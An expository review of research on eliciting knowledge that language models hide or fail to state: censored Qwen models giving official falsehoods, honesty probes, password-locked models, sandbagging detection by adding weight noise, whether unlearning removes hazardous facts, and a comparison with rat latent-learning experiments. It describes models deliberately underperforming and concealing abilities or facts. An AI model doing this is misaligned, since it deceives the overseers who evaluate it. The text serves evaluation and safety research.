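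Fine-tuning complicates this account. Training on Alpaca, the general chat dataset, also made the models more truthful, which would be expected if any further training wears the censorship away. But when the researchers replaced only the answers in Alpaca with ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit disappeared. The content of the answers therefore matters, even though the dataset was not about censored subjects. Casademunt and colleagues raise the possibility that the original answers, which came from a Western model, moved the Qwen models towards "non-Chinese values". That would change whose point of view the model adopts, which is different from making it more honest or weakening the suppression. Plain text continuation may work similarly, because it has the model write as another character. The completions often also include the censored claims, but attribute them to the censored system.

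Refusals and false claims also seem to have partly separate causes. In single replies from the smaller model, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the share of replies that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. An auditor who measured only refusals would have missed the increase in false claims.

### Whether the methods taught the facts

None of the tested methods used data about the censored subjects. The prefills chosen for the test only turned the question into the beginning of an answer. Honesty training was the most likely to add outside knowledge, because some of the available datasets contained answers written by Claude. The researchers therefore had the Qwen models rewrite those answers, and the rewrites generally worked better. The dataset used in the final test came from Qwen3-32B. One of its examples is about passing an English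 exam, which is unlikely to teach a model who drafted Charter 08. This is good evidence that the methods brought out what the models had already learned.

The method doesn't rule out guessing. The document used for plain text continuation states that the official version is wrong, and a model could easily guess some facts in the answer key from that alone. For an incident at a Hong Kong metro station, the key includes the claims that videos circulated widely and that the lack of a transparent investigation increased public suspicion. A model might generate the same claims about many other incidents. Running the method on invented events would show how often this happens.

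The sample transcripts also show how much a model may still get wrong when it stops repeating the official line. In one, the question is how the Chinese authorities treated Liu Xiaobo's relatives after he won the Nobel Peace Prize. His wife is Liu Xia, but replies obtained with the researchers' methods call her Liu Xiaoyu, Zhang Lili, Wang Jie and Zhao Weigui. The reply with the first name received credit for nine facts and no contradictions, because a wrong name counts only if it contradicts a fact in the key. Its overall honesty score was 20 out of 100. Qwen3-32B appears to have learned that the authorities detained or harassed Liu's wife, but not to have learned her identity well.

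### Models as judges of their own answers

A model that gives false answers may still be able to recognise them. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In another version of the test, they asked the model whether its last reply contained inaccurate or biased statements. They left out answers that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers passed. Guessing would give 50%.

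| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, as if judging another | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The paper describes self-judgement as close to the uncensored upper bound. That description fits Qwen3-32B, which was 5.5 points behind, better than the smaller model, which was 13 behind. GPT-4.1-mini has an advantage as a judge because the answer key came from its own replies.

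The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked the smaller model to confess, it admitted to problems after 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. Someone who asked only this question would have concluded that the model couldn't tell its false answers from its true ones.

A model's success at judging its own answers is weaker evidence of factual knowledge than it seems. The judge had to flag biased and evasive answers as well as false ones, so it could have correctly flagged many by recognising the stock phrases of official statements, without knowledge of the events.

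There is a similar difficulty with the probes, which may be responding to signs of a deceptive role or an official tone more than to falsehood itself. Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success on censored answers as further evidence that the models represent whether those answers are true. The researchers trained the probes on pairs of conversations in which the assistant made the same true statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. On TruthfulQA, where the probes had to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, their AUROC was only 0.606 for Qwen3-32B and 0.527 for the smaller model, compared with 0.791 and 0.817 on a dataset of role-played deception. Qwen3-32B's probe also flagged 43% of truthful answers on the censored subjects, although the researchers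 had calibrated it to flag 1% of ordinary chat.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not produce

Language models also fail to state facts that nobody has trained them to withhold. Gekhman and colleagues studied this with questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer got the higher score.

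The researchers compared a linear classifier on the model's activations with three external scores: the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. They scored the model's most likely answer, 1,000 sampled answers and the reference answer, which they had to add for 64% of the questions.

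One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
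| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so the knowledge score is 3/8, or 0.375. The classifier ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs and scores 1. Gekhman and colleagues call this full knowledge, meaning only that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The classifier gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it scores "Volvo" just 0.015 above "BMW Group".

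Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it did write "Volvo". For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first but the model never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Taking each model's most likely answer gave an average accuracy of 21.2%, and taking the classifier's highest-scoring answer from 1,000 samples raised it to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates when it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%, so for many questions the classifier would have selected the right answer if it had been among the samples.

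To keep the classifier from learning the facts itself, the researchers removed overlaps between the training and test questions, including cases where the person named in a training question was the answer to a test question. They also trained it mainly on facts that the model probably knew, pairing a correct answer with a wrong one that the model had produced. The model would often have assigned a low probability to invented wrong answers, so the classifier might have learned to detect likelihood instead of correctness.

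### How much of this knowledge is really hidden

P(True) was the best external score for every model and type of question, and it explains much of why Llama's gap was small. Some of the knowledge that a model doesn't produce can therefore be found without access to its activations, by asking it to check an answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it had not been trained on, which looks like a case of hidden knowledge.

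The researchers then subtracted the model's output score for "NO" from its score for "YES". This margin alone ranked the inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was always above zero, so the model always answered "YES". Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins on zero and kept much of their order. In larger versions of the model, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.010 and then 0.008.

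Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That conclusion is too strong for the study by Gekhman and colleagues, which Villuri's group did not rerun. The measure in that study depends only on how answers to the same question are ranked, so a misplaced cutoff can't have produced the gap it found. Villuri's group also tested only synthetic English tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. But their result suggests that unrelated examples may have helped the censored models simply by changing which replies the models tended to give, without changing what they knew.

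Their second objection applies more widely. When models wrote out conclusions in full, a classifier using ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Much of the probes' accuracy could therefore have come from such features. Names of companies and spouses offer fewer of them, but it would still be useful to compare the probes with a classifier that sees only the question and answer.

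Other studies find a similar pattern with different tests. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to find the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own choices. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) estimated economic statistics from the activations of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples was often more accurate than the models' written answers, especially for less common statistics. Neither result alone shows that the output scores lacked the information, because labels can help a decoder correct a model's systematic errors, as moving the cutoff did for Villuri and colleagues.

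*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's activations contain information about the correctness of its answers that an outsider could not work out. It compares a classifier trained on the model's own activations with one trained on another model's. If both predict equally well which questions the first model will answer correctly, they may be relying on something general, such as the difficulty of the question. The paper finds that testing on a random sample of questions is not enough to show that a model has such privileged knowledge.

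### Without a planted answer

Cywiński and colleagues knew what their secret-keeping models had learned and could compare them with the original models. An answer key for a released model lists what is true, but not what the model learned. Even after honesty training, the smaller Qwen model failed to state about 27% of the facts. It may still have been suppressing them or never have learned them. GPT-4.1-mini's success with the same facts doesn't show whether the Qwen model learned them, because the two models were trained differently.

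A correct answer can also be ambiguous. A classifier that picks the right spouse from a list may be using information the model has stored about the marriage, or only information that the two names come from the same country and period. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing facts that are hard to guess, but a ranking of answers can't show which information the classifier used.

Training data could provide some of the missing evidence. *LUMOS* (2026) observes that studies of what models know, whether based on outputs or activations, rarely check the models' training data. If the name of Liu Xiaobo's wife appeared often in Qwen's training text, ignorance would be a less likely explanation for the wrong names. If it never appeared, no elicitation method would be likely to recover it.

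## Retraining or disturbing a model to see whether an ability returns

Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can still retrain the model. They choose a body of knowledge that the model doesn't show, train the model on one part, and test it on the rest. If a little retraining leads the model to give correct answers that were not in the retraining material, it had probably already stored them.

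Memory research has a similar test. In 1885, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn lists of nonsense syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he could no longer recite them. Psychologists call this effect savings:

savings = (repetitions to learn − repetitions to relearn) ÷ repetitions to learn

If a learner needed 20 repetitions to memorise a list the first time and 12 the second, the savings are 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. Some trace of the list had survived, unless the learner had become better at memorising lists in general, which testing the learner on a new list would show. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), observed something similar in neural networks. Fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability without changing the ability itself, and further training on a relevant task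 then revives it with few examples.

For a language model, however, there is usually no record of how many steps it needed to learn a particular fact in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of steps needed to relearn a fact therefore can't establish, by itself, whether the fact was hidden or removed.

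### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a weak one when it did not:

training data = {question → weak answer} and {password + question + password → strong answer}

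For coding, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the weak ones from the much smaller Pythia-1B. Most of the questions with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn the exact phrase. The researchers could use the password to confirm the ability was still there, then try to restore it without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains less information than a full solution. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have changed which of its learned behaviours the model showed.

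Training on one category or difficulty level of maths problems also restored performance on the others, and a model locked on both coding and maths recovered on both after training on only one. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, how far recovery spread varied by subject. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the model represents correct answers in general more prominently than correct answers in a particular subject, such as biology.

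Retraining can fail to recover an ability if the demonstrations are unsuitable. Models trained on reference explanations of why a piece of code was wrong never matched their performance with the password. They did match it when the demonstrations came from the strong model itself, so the locked model probably couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a model of middling ability, produced scores above Llama's own but often far below those with the password. An auditor with only mediocre demonstrations could therefore badly underestimate a model's ability.

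The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own solutions and trains on the ones a grader marks correct. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining errors. It did worse on maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

These locks appear to have been fragile. On two of the four main tasks, training on a few of the *weak* model's answers slightly raised the scores. Those answers can't have taught the model to do better, so training on them presumably disturbed the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this disturbance explains only a small part of the recovery from good demonstrations. In a separate experiment with small networks that composed simple functions, networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later by fine-tuning. A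 single demonstration may therefore not be enough for a model that learned to conceal an ability during pretraining.

### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, and noise does not. As with the planted secrets, the hope is that concealment is more fragile than the ability it conceals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes earlier work by Tice and colleagues (2024), who added random noise to the weights of sandbagging models, meaning models that deliberately underperform. Some noisy versions scored higher than the original, whereas noise tended to lower the scores of ordinary models. The measure is

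improvement ratio = best accuracy at any noise level ÷ accuracy without noise

so a model that scores 40% without noise and 50% at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.25. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tried an adapted version, with a more restricted kind of noise, and found ratios of up to 1.25 for one sandbagging model on two sets of difficult questions. But it judged the method unreliable overall. Noise also could not distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, where a model hides nothing but the usual prompts don't bring out its best performance. An improvement may still show that a model can do better than it normally does, without showing why it normally does worse.

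Luck can also raise the ratio, because it uses the best of several attempts. Suppose a researcher tests ten noisy versions of a model on 100 questions each, and the noise has no effect, so each version has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly. If their results are independent, the best version will score about 47.5% on average, which gives a ratio of 1.19. More questions and repeated runs reduce this error, but running the model so many times takes a lot of computation when the tasks are long.

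### Testing whether unlearning removed the facts

With unlearning, there is no password to confirm that anything remains. Deeb and Roger therefore began with a definition of removal. Information about a question is gone only if the weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the answer been different. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

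I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At zero, even someone with full access to the weights could only guess between the two years.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by retraining. They divided each set of unlearned facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four groups, and tested it on the fifth. Three of the sets covered material that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They compared three unlearning methods: training the model away from the correct text, training it on wrong answers, and RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on the target material. To check that the methods removed facts and not just a way of phrasing them, they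 wrote the facts as ordinary sentences for unlearning but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For the facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, among models whose unlearning had lowered their accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. With more aggressive unlearning using RMU, many of the dates were still recoverable even when the model had become nearly useless on other material.

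The 88% includes lucky guesses, since a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. The model would then have regained about 80% of the original's margin over guessing. This correction doesn't change the conclusion that most of the information was still there.

### Why the facts have to be independent

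Knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. If retraining on the first fact helps a model answer a question about the second, the answer must have been in the model's weights before retraining.

Suppose a researcher has 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and three models: the original, one that has unlearned all 500 answers, and one that was never trained on them. She retrains each model on 400 of the questions and tests it on the other 100.

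| Model | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Unlearned | 30% | 71% |
| Never taught | 25% | 31% |

The unlearned model gains 41 points. The never-taught model gains 6, perhaps because it has become familiar with the format or better at ruling out silly options, and these points are new learning. The share of the remaining gap that the unlearned model recovers is

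(71 − 31) ÷ (80 − 31) = 40 ÷ 49 = 82%

Now suppose that many of the 100 test questions are reworded versions of training questions, and the never-taught model reaches 65%. The unlearned model still scores 71%, but the share falls to (71 − 65) ÷ (80 − 65), or 40%, and is based on a difference of only 6 points. Without the never-taught model, the researcher couldn't distinguish these two cases.

Deeb and Roger ran this control with their fourth set of facts, the birth years of invented people. After retraining, a model that had never seen these facts scored 31.2%, about 6 points above chance. This was the highest score from a search over several training settings, so the gap may be partly luck.

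In the same set, a small amount of overlap changed the results. In an early version, a few of the invented people shared a name but had different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned birthdays. A reviewer asked about duplicates, and Deeb and Roger replaced them. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. The model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is more superficial and easier to remove. If so, unlearning tests that first teach a model invented facts could make the methods look better than they are.

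The need for independent questions also limits what researchers can test. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity after removing those that relied on a shared skill or seemed too similar. They couldn't apply the test to a skill such as programming, because practising some exercises helps with the rest.

Retraining might also fail if a model hides each fact separately, so that exposing one leaves the others hidden. To test this, Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts should still have been in the first half. The model also had to keep other people's birthdays, which forced it to hide the ones being unlearned person by person. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on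 the others to 83%. Deeb and Roger still expect the method to miss facts whose concealment is spread over different parts of the network, so failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone.

### Why some knowledge returns slowly or not at all

Later studies have found several reasons why hidden knowledge might not return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) retrained unlearned models on harmless text that resembled the forgotten material in either topic or sentence structure. With one unlearning method, text on the same topic restored nothing even after many steps, while text with the same sentence structure restored the forgotten keywords after a few. A researcher who had tried only the same-topic text would have concluded that the facts were gone. Similar structure may also help explain Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, since their retraining and test questions had the same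 format. But a shared format can't supply the answers, and the model that was never taught the facts had the same advantage.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found a sharper contrast between training on a secret and training on other material. After various edits meant to suppress the secret, training directly on it raised its probability above 0.90 in one to three steps. The paper concludes that a secret which returns in one step was never removed. The step counts alone are weak evidence for this, because the training text contains the secret and even the unedited model took two steps. The comparison also lacks a count for a model that had never learned the secret, which is needed to measure how much earlier learning sped up the retraining.

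A probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model. Yet after 50 steps of training on material that left the secret out, the model assigned the secret a probability below 0.0026. Retraining that avoids the secret can therefore fail to bring it back even when a trace remains in the activations, so a probe provides better evidence of whether that trace exists.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why recovery speeds differ. It divides the change that unlearning makes to a model's activations into directions, and considers how much the activations vary along each one during retraining. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that retraining has reversed after t steps is

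share reversed = 1 − e^(−cσ²t)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If a direction with a variance of 1 is 90% restored after five steps, one with a variance of 0.01 needs 500 steps to recover as much. Information stored along low-variance directions could be fully present and still return slowly. The number of steps therefore depends on how accessible the information is to training, as well as on whether it is present.

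A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their accuracy on the forgotten material before and after. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions seemed to resist retraining. To distinguish real resistance from general collapse, the paper checked whether unlearning had also changed how the model processes unrelated material. Versions that unlearning had barely changed also regained little, because they had lost little accuracy.

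The versions whose processing of the forgotten material had changed most tended to regain the most accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 versions), so a large internal change is not evidence of lasting removal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressing an answer, weakening the underlying representation, and removing the information from both outputs and internal representations. It classifies most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression.

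### Models that never saw the material

A model that was never taught the facts is easy to make when the facts are invented birthdays, but for ordinary knowledge someone has to repeat the pretraining without it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters, training each on 550 billion tokens. They removed biology documents that might be relevant to biological threats, using a list of technical terms and, for one version, a classifier that reviewed some of the flagged documents. The stricter version removed 8–9% of all documents. In a test set, the list caught 98% of the documents it should have caught, so the models probably still saw a little of the material.

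For comparison, they took a model trained on the unfiltered data and suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking, which trains a network to redirect its activations on harmful text while leaving them unchanged on other text. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the removed biology. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned in the circuit-broken models, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles can't have taught the answers, because the filtered models were fine-tuned on them too. This is the study's clearest evidence that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in place.

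Training the filtered models directly on the removed subject could teach it to them for the first time. They still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

| Kind of model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, long answers | often one demonstration | most of the ability returned |
| Password-locked, MMLU | a few hundred demonstrations | most of the ability returned |
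| Unlearned, facts from pretraining | 628 related questions | at least 88% of the original accuracy |
| Circuit-broken | unrelated articles | the knowledge quickly returned |
| Filtered | 10,000 steps on the removed subject | still substantially resistant |

The table combines different models, tasks and measures, so it gives only a rough idea of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues also list ten earlier studies of retraining, whose longest runs ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. These figures are the most steps each study tried, not the number needed to restore the knowledge, and some runs continued well after it had returned. Elsewhere, O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo the existing safeguards.

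The filtered models also show that a score can rise without knowledge returning. Choosing the longest option gave a score of 46% on the original biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34–35%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models performed near chance when they had to score each answer without seeing the other options.

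Two attempts to raise the filtered models' scores had similarly misleading results. Optimised disturbances to the activations, which are far more targeted than random noise, were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not when the options were hidden. Training on documents rewritten to contain *false* biology also often raised the scores, although those documents were unlikely to teach the right answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that in both cases the models got better at exploiting the test. An improvement after noise or retraining therefore needs the same check on a model that never had the knowledge.

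The filtered models' low scores were not due to unfamiliarity with exams. Training on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model's score by 2.1 points and a filtered model's by 2.0, so the gap between them barely changed. The filtered models could also answer biology questions when the prompt included the relevant passage, so they could still understand and use such information.

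Filtering is an imperfect control for relearning speed because it removed whole documents. The filtered models may therefore also lack background knowledge that would have made the missing facts easier to learn, which may explain some of the difference in training time. Their scores on school and college biology held up, but they probably lost more of the specialised context around the missing facts.

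## Animals that learned without reward or with the response blocked

O'Brien and colleagues needed models that had never seen the removed biology in order to interpret what retraining did. Psychologists in the 1920s needed a similar comparison to find out whether hungry rats learn a maze that contains no food. They later put food at the end of the maze and compared these rats' improvement with that of rats that had found food there from the start.

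Croake (1973) explains in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, a critical review of the maze experiments, that stimulus-response theorists such as Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull thought learning required a response followed by a reinforcer, such as food. Tolman thought that animals also learn what leads to what, with or without a reward.

### Food on the eleventh day

Hugh Blodgett published the first major experiment on learning without reward in 1929. His hungry rats ran through a maze with six choice points. At each, one alley led onwards and the other was a dead end. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, while another found an empty box until day seven. Croake reports that on day seven the second group was still entering as many dead ends as on day one. Once these rats found food, their errors fell almost immediately to about the level of the first group.

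Tolman and Honzik (1930) used a longer maze, with 14 choice points and doors that stopped the rats from turning back. Each rat ran once a day for 17 days. They compared three groups of rats, two from one of their studies and the third from another.

| Group | Days 1–10 | Days 11–17 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Food | Food | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | No food | No food | Fell a little |
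| Late-fed | No food | Food | Fell sharply on day 12 |

In Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze*, which is based on the published data, the late-fed rats do as well as the always-fed ones from day 12 onwards. Ormrod (2008) notes in another textbook that they did even better.

The speed of the change is the evidence that the late-fed rats had learned earlier. They first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so they had received only one reward before the run on day 12, the first that food could have improved. The always-fed rats had also received one reward before their second run, yet they still made many errors on it. If food alone taught the route, one reward should have helped both groups about equally, so the late-fed rats must have learned something during their ten unrewarded runs.

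Knowledge of the route may not explain the late-fed rats' performance. By day 12, they had spent far more time in the maze than the always-fed rats had by day 2, and experimenters had handled them more often, so they may have been calmer. In his doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), Philip Jensen argues that no control group can fully solve this problem. Rats that sit in a plain enclosure don't experience progressing through a maze, and rats that run a different maze may learn habits that interfere with the test.

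A sudden improvement also does not show that the rats had a map. The late-fed rats ran the same maze from the same starting point throughout, so they could have simply memorised a series of turns. Tolman distinguished a strip map, which connects the animal's position to the goal by a single path, from a comprehensive map, which covers more of the surroundings. Only an animal with a comprehensive map should choose a suitable new route when its starting point changes or its usual path is closed.

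In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used the sunburst maze to test whether rats learn a map. They trained rats on one indirect route, then blocked it and opened several new paths, and reported that the rats could take a shortcut to the goal. Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to replicate this result. The original maze also had a lamp near the goal, so the rats might have headed towards the light without using a map. The evidence that rats learn before they find food is therefore considerably better than the evidence that they learn a map.

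Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps is also a less clear break with behaviourism than psychologists often suggest. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading it as a break distorts the article by judging it in the light of later psychology.

### What could have rewarded the unfed rats

A behaviourist can accept that the late-fed rats had learned before day 11 but deny that this learning went unrewarded. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a second textbook figure, describes the never-fed rats' progress over 17 days as real but small, and Ormrod also notes some improvement before any food appeared. Philip Jensen cites Reynolds's repetition of Blodgett's experiment as evidence that this kind of learning appears in performance. In some experiments, rats began to avoid dead ends after as little as 15 minutes.

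Several things might have rewarded them. *Tell me why*, a review of episodic memory, describes getting out of the maze as a small reward for the rats that never found food. The experimenter usually lifted each rat out of the end box, so reaching that box was the last thing the rat did before its release. Getting out of a dead end may be rewarding too. In 1951, MacCorquodale and Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze for two days with no food or water in it. When later placed at the entrance, the rats tended to avoid the dead ends and take the correct path to the empty food box. MacCorquodale and Meehl attributed this to the relief of escaping from dead ends.

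Small rewards could produce only weak habits, so a behaviourist also has to explain why performance improved so abruptly. Meehl and MacCorquodale proposed that finding food makes the maze itself arouse a drive for food, which adds to ordinary hunger and multiplies the habits already present:

tendency to take an alley = habit strength × drive

Suppose that ten days of small rewards have given the correct alley a habit strength of 0.5 and the dead end one of 0.4. With a drive of 2, the tendencies are 1.0 and 0.8, a difference of 0.2. If finding food raises the drive to 10, they become 5 and 4, a difference of 1.0. Suppose also that the difference varies randomly from moment to moment, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rat would then choose correctly about 66% of the time before finding food and 98% afterwards. Over 14 choices, its errors would fall from about five per run to about one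 every three runs, although neither habit has changed.

Proponents of this explanation agree that the rats knew more on day 11 than they had shown. They dispute only whether the rats could have learned it without any reward. The two questions are easy to confuse because experimenters used the same mazes to study both. Blodgett introduced the term "latent learning" for any learning that might not appear in performance, but Philip Jensen observes that by the 1950s the debate had shifted to whether learning needs reinforcement.

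### A divided record

Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the experiments on latent learning in 1951, sorted them into four designs, and concluded that the effect was real. The table gives the results that Croake and Philip Jensen report for each design.

| What happened before the test | What changed for the test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Runs through a maze with no reward | Food appeared | Six successes, two failures |
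| Free exploration of an empty maze | Food appeared | Nine successes, two failures |
| Runs past food or water while the rats wanted neither | The rats became hungry or thirsty | Contradictory |
| Runs by hungry or thirsty rats past something they did not need | The rats came to need it | Contradictory |

The counts are Croake's, and he was somewhat lenient about what he counted as a success. He included an exploration study by Karn and Porter even though he reports that its results, while in the expected direction, were not statistically significant.

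The experiments with food and water fit Tolman's account least well. On his account, a rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty could still learn that food is on the left and water is on the right. Kendler trained rats in this state in a T-shaped maze and then made them hungry or thirsty, but they didn't choose the appropriate side often enough to rule out chance. Spence and Lippitt's rats chose correctly on the first test but failed to switch when their need changed the next day. Maltzman's rats, which could join a cage-mate after passing the food or water, also failed. Meehl and MacCorquodale did get a positive result, after 40 training runs in a maze with an extra turn on each side.

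Croake offers explanations for most of the failures. Dry food may confuse hunger with thirst, end boxes may look too similar, a companion may distract the rat, and Kendler had only 12 animals. Each explanation is plausible, but Croake applies them after the fact and mostly to results he needs to explain away. When a rat fails, the test cannot show whether it never learned where the water was or learned this but could not connect it with its new thirst.

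Kendler and Maltzman each published a reply to Thistlethwaite in 1952, and Maltzman challenged Thistlethwaite's interpretation of the two designs with the best record. Philip Jensen later tested an alternative explanation that doesn't rely on cognitive maps or food. Elicitation theory, developed by his adviser M. R. Denny, holds that rats tire of whatever they meet repeatedly. A dead end keeps them in the same surroundings, so, according to the theory, they learn to avoid it, and this avoidance looks like knowledge of the route once food appears.

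He let rats explore the test maze for six hours over two days, kept control rats in a smaller maze of the same type, and then had both groups run the test maze for food. The rats that had explored the test maze did better than the controls if its dead ends were open during exploration. They did no better if he closed off the dead ends during exploration and opened them for the test, or if the maze had no dead ends and let the rats move freely between many routes.

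These results suggest that avoiding dead ends accounts for much of the benefit of exploration. They are weaker evidence that the rats had no map. In the second experiment, a rat that knew the way might still have investigated the newly opened alleys because they were novel. In the third, so many routes led to the food that knowing the layout may have helped little. The kind of exploration matters in other mazes too. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which different forms of earlier exposure had significantly different effects on how rats later learned to reach a reward.

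Little of this dispute reached students. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. He found persistent claims that the experiments had proved reinforcement unnecessary, that behavioural theories could not explain the results, and that Tolman's map was therefore the only explanation. But Hull had added an incentive term to his theory to try to accommodate these findings. Jensen also objects to describing B. F. Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought that learning required reinforcement. Croake had grouped Skinner with Hull and Thorndike in this way.

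### Keeping the rewards equal

Some experiments control for hidden rewards, such as being taken out of the maze. Over three nights, Buxton put rats into a maze with 12 choice points and removed them at various places, so that they would not associate leaving the maze with the end box. He then placed each hungry rat in that box, let it eat a few bites there for the first time, and moved it to the start. Rats that had explored the maze were better at finding their way back to the food than rats that had not. They had never run to food in this maze before the test, so food could not have strengthened the correct turns.

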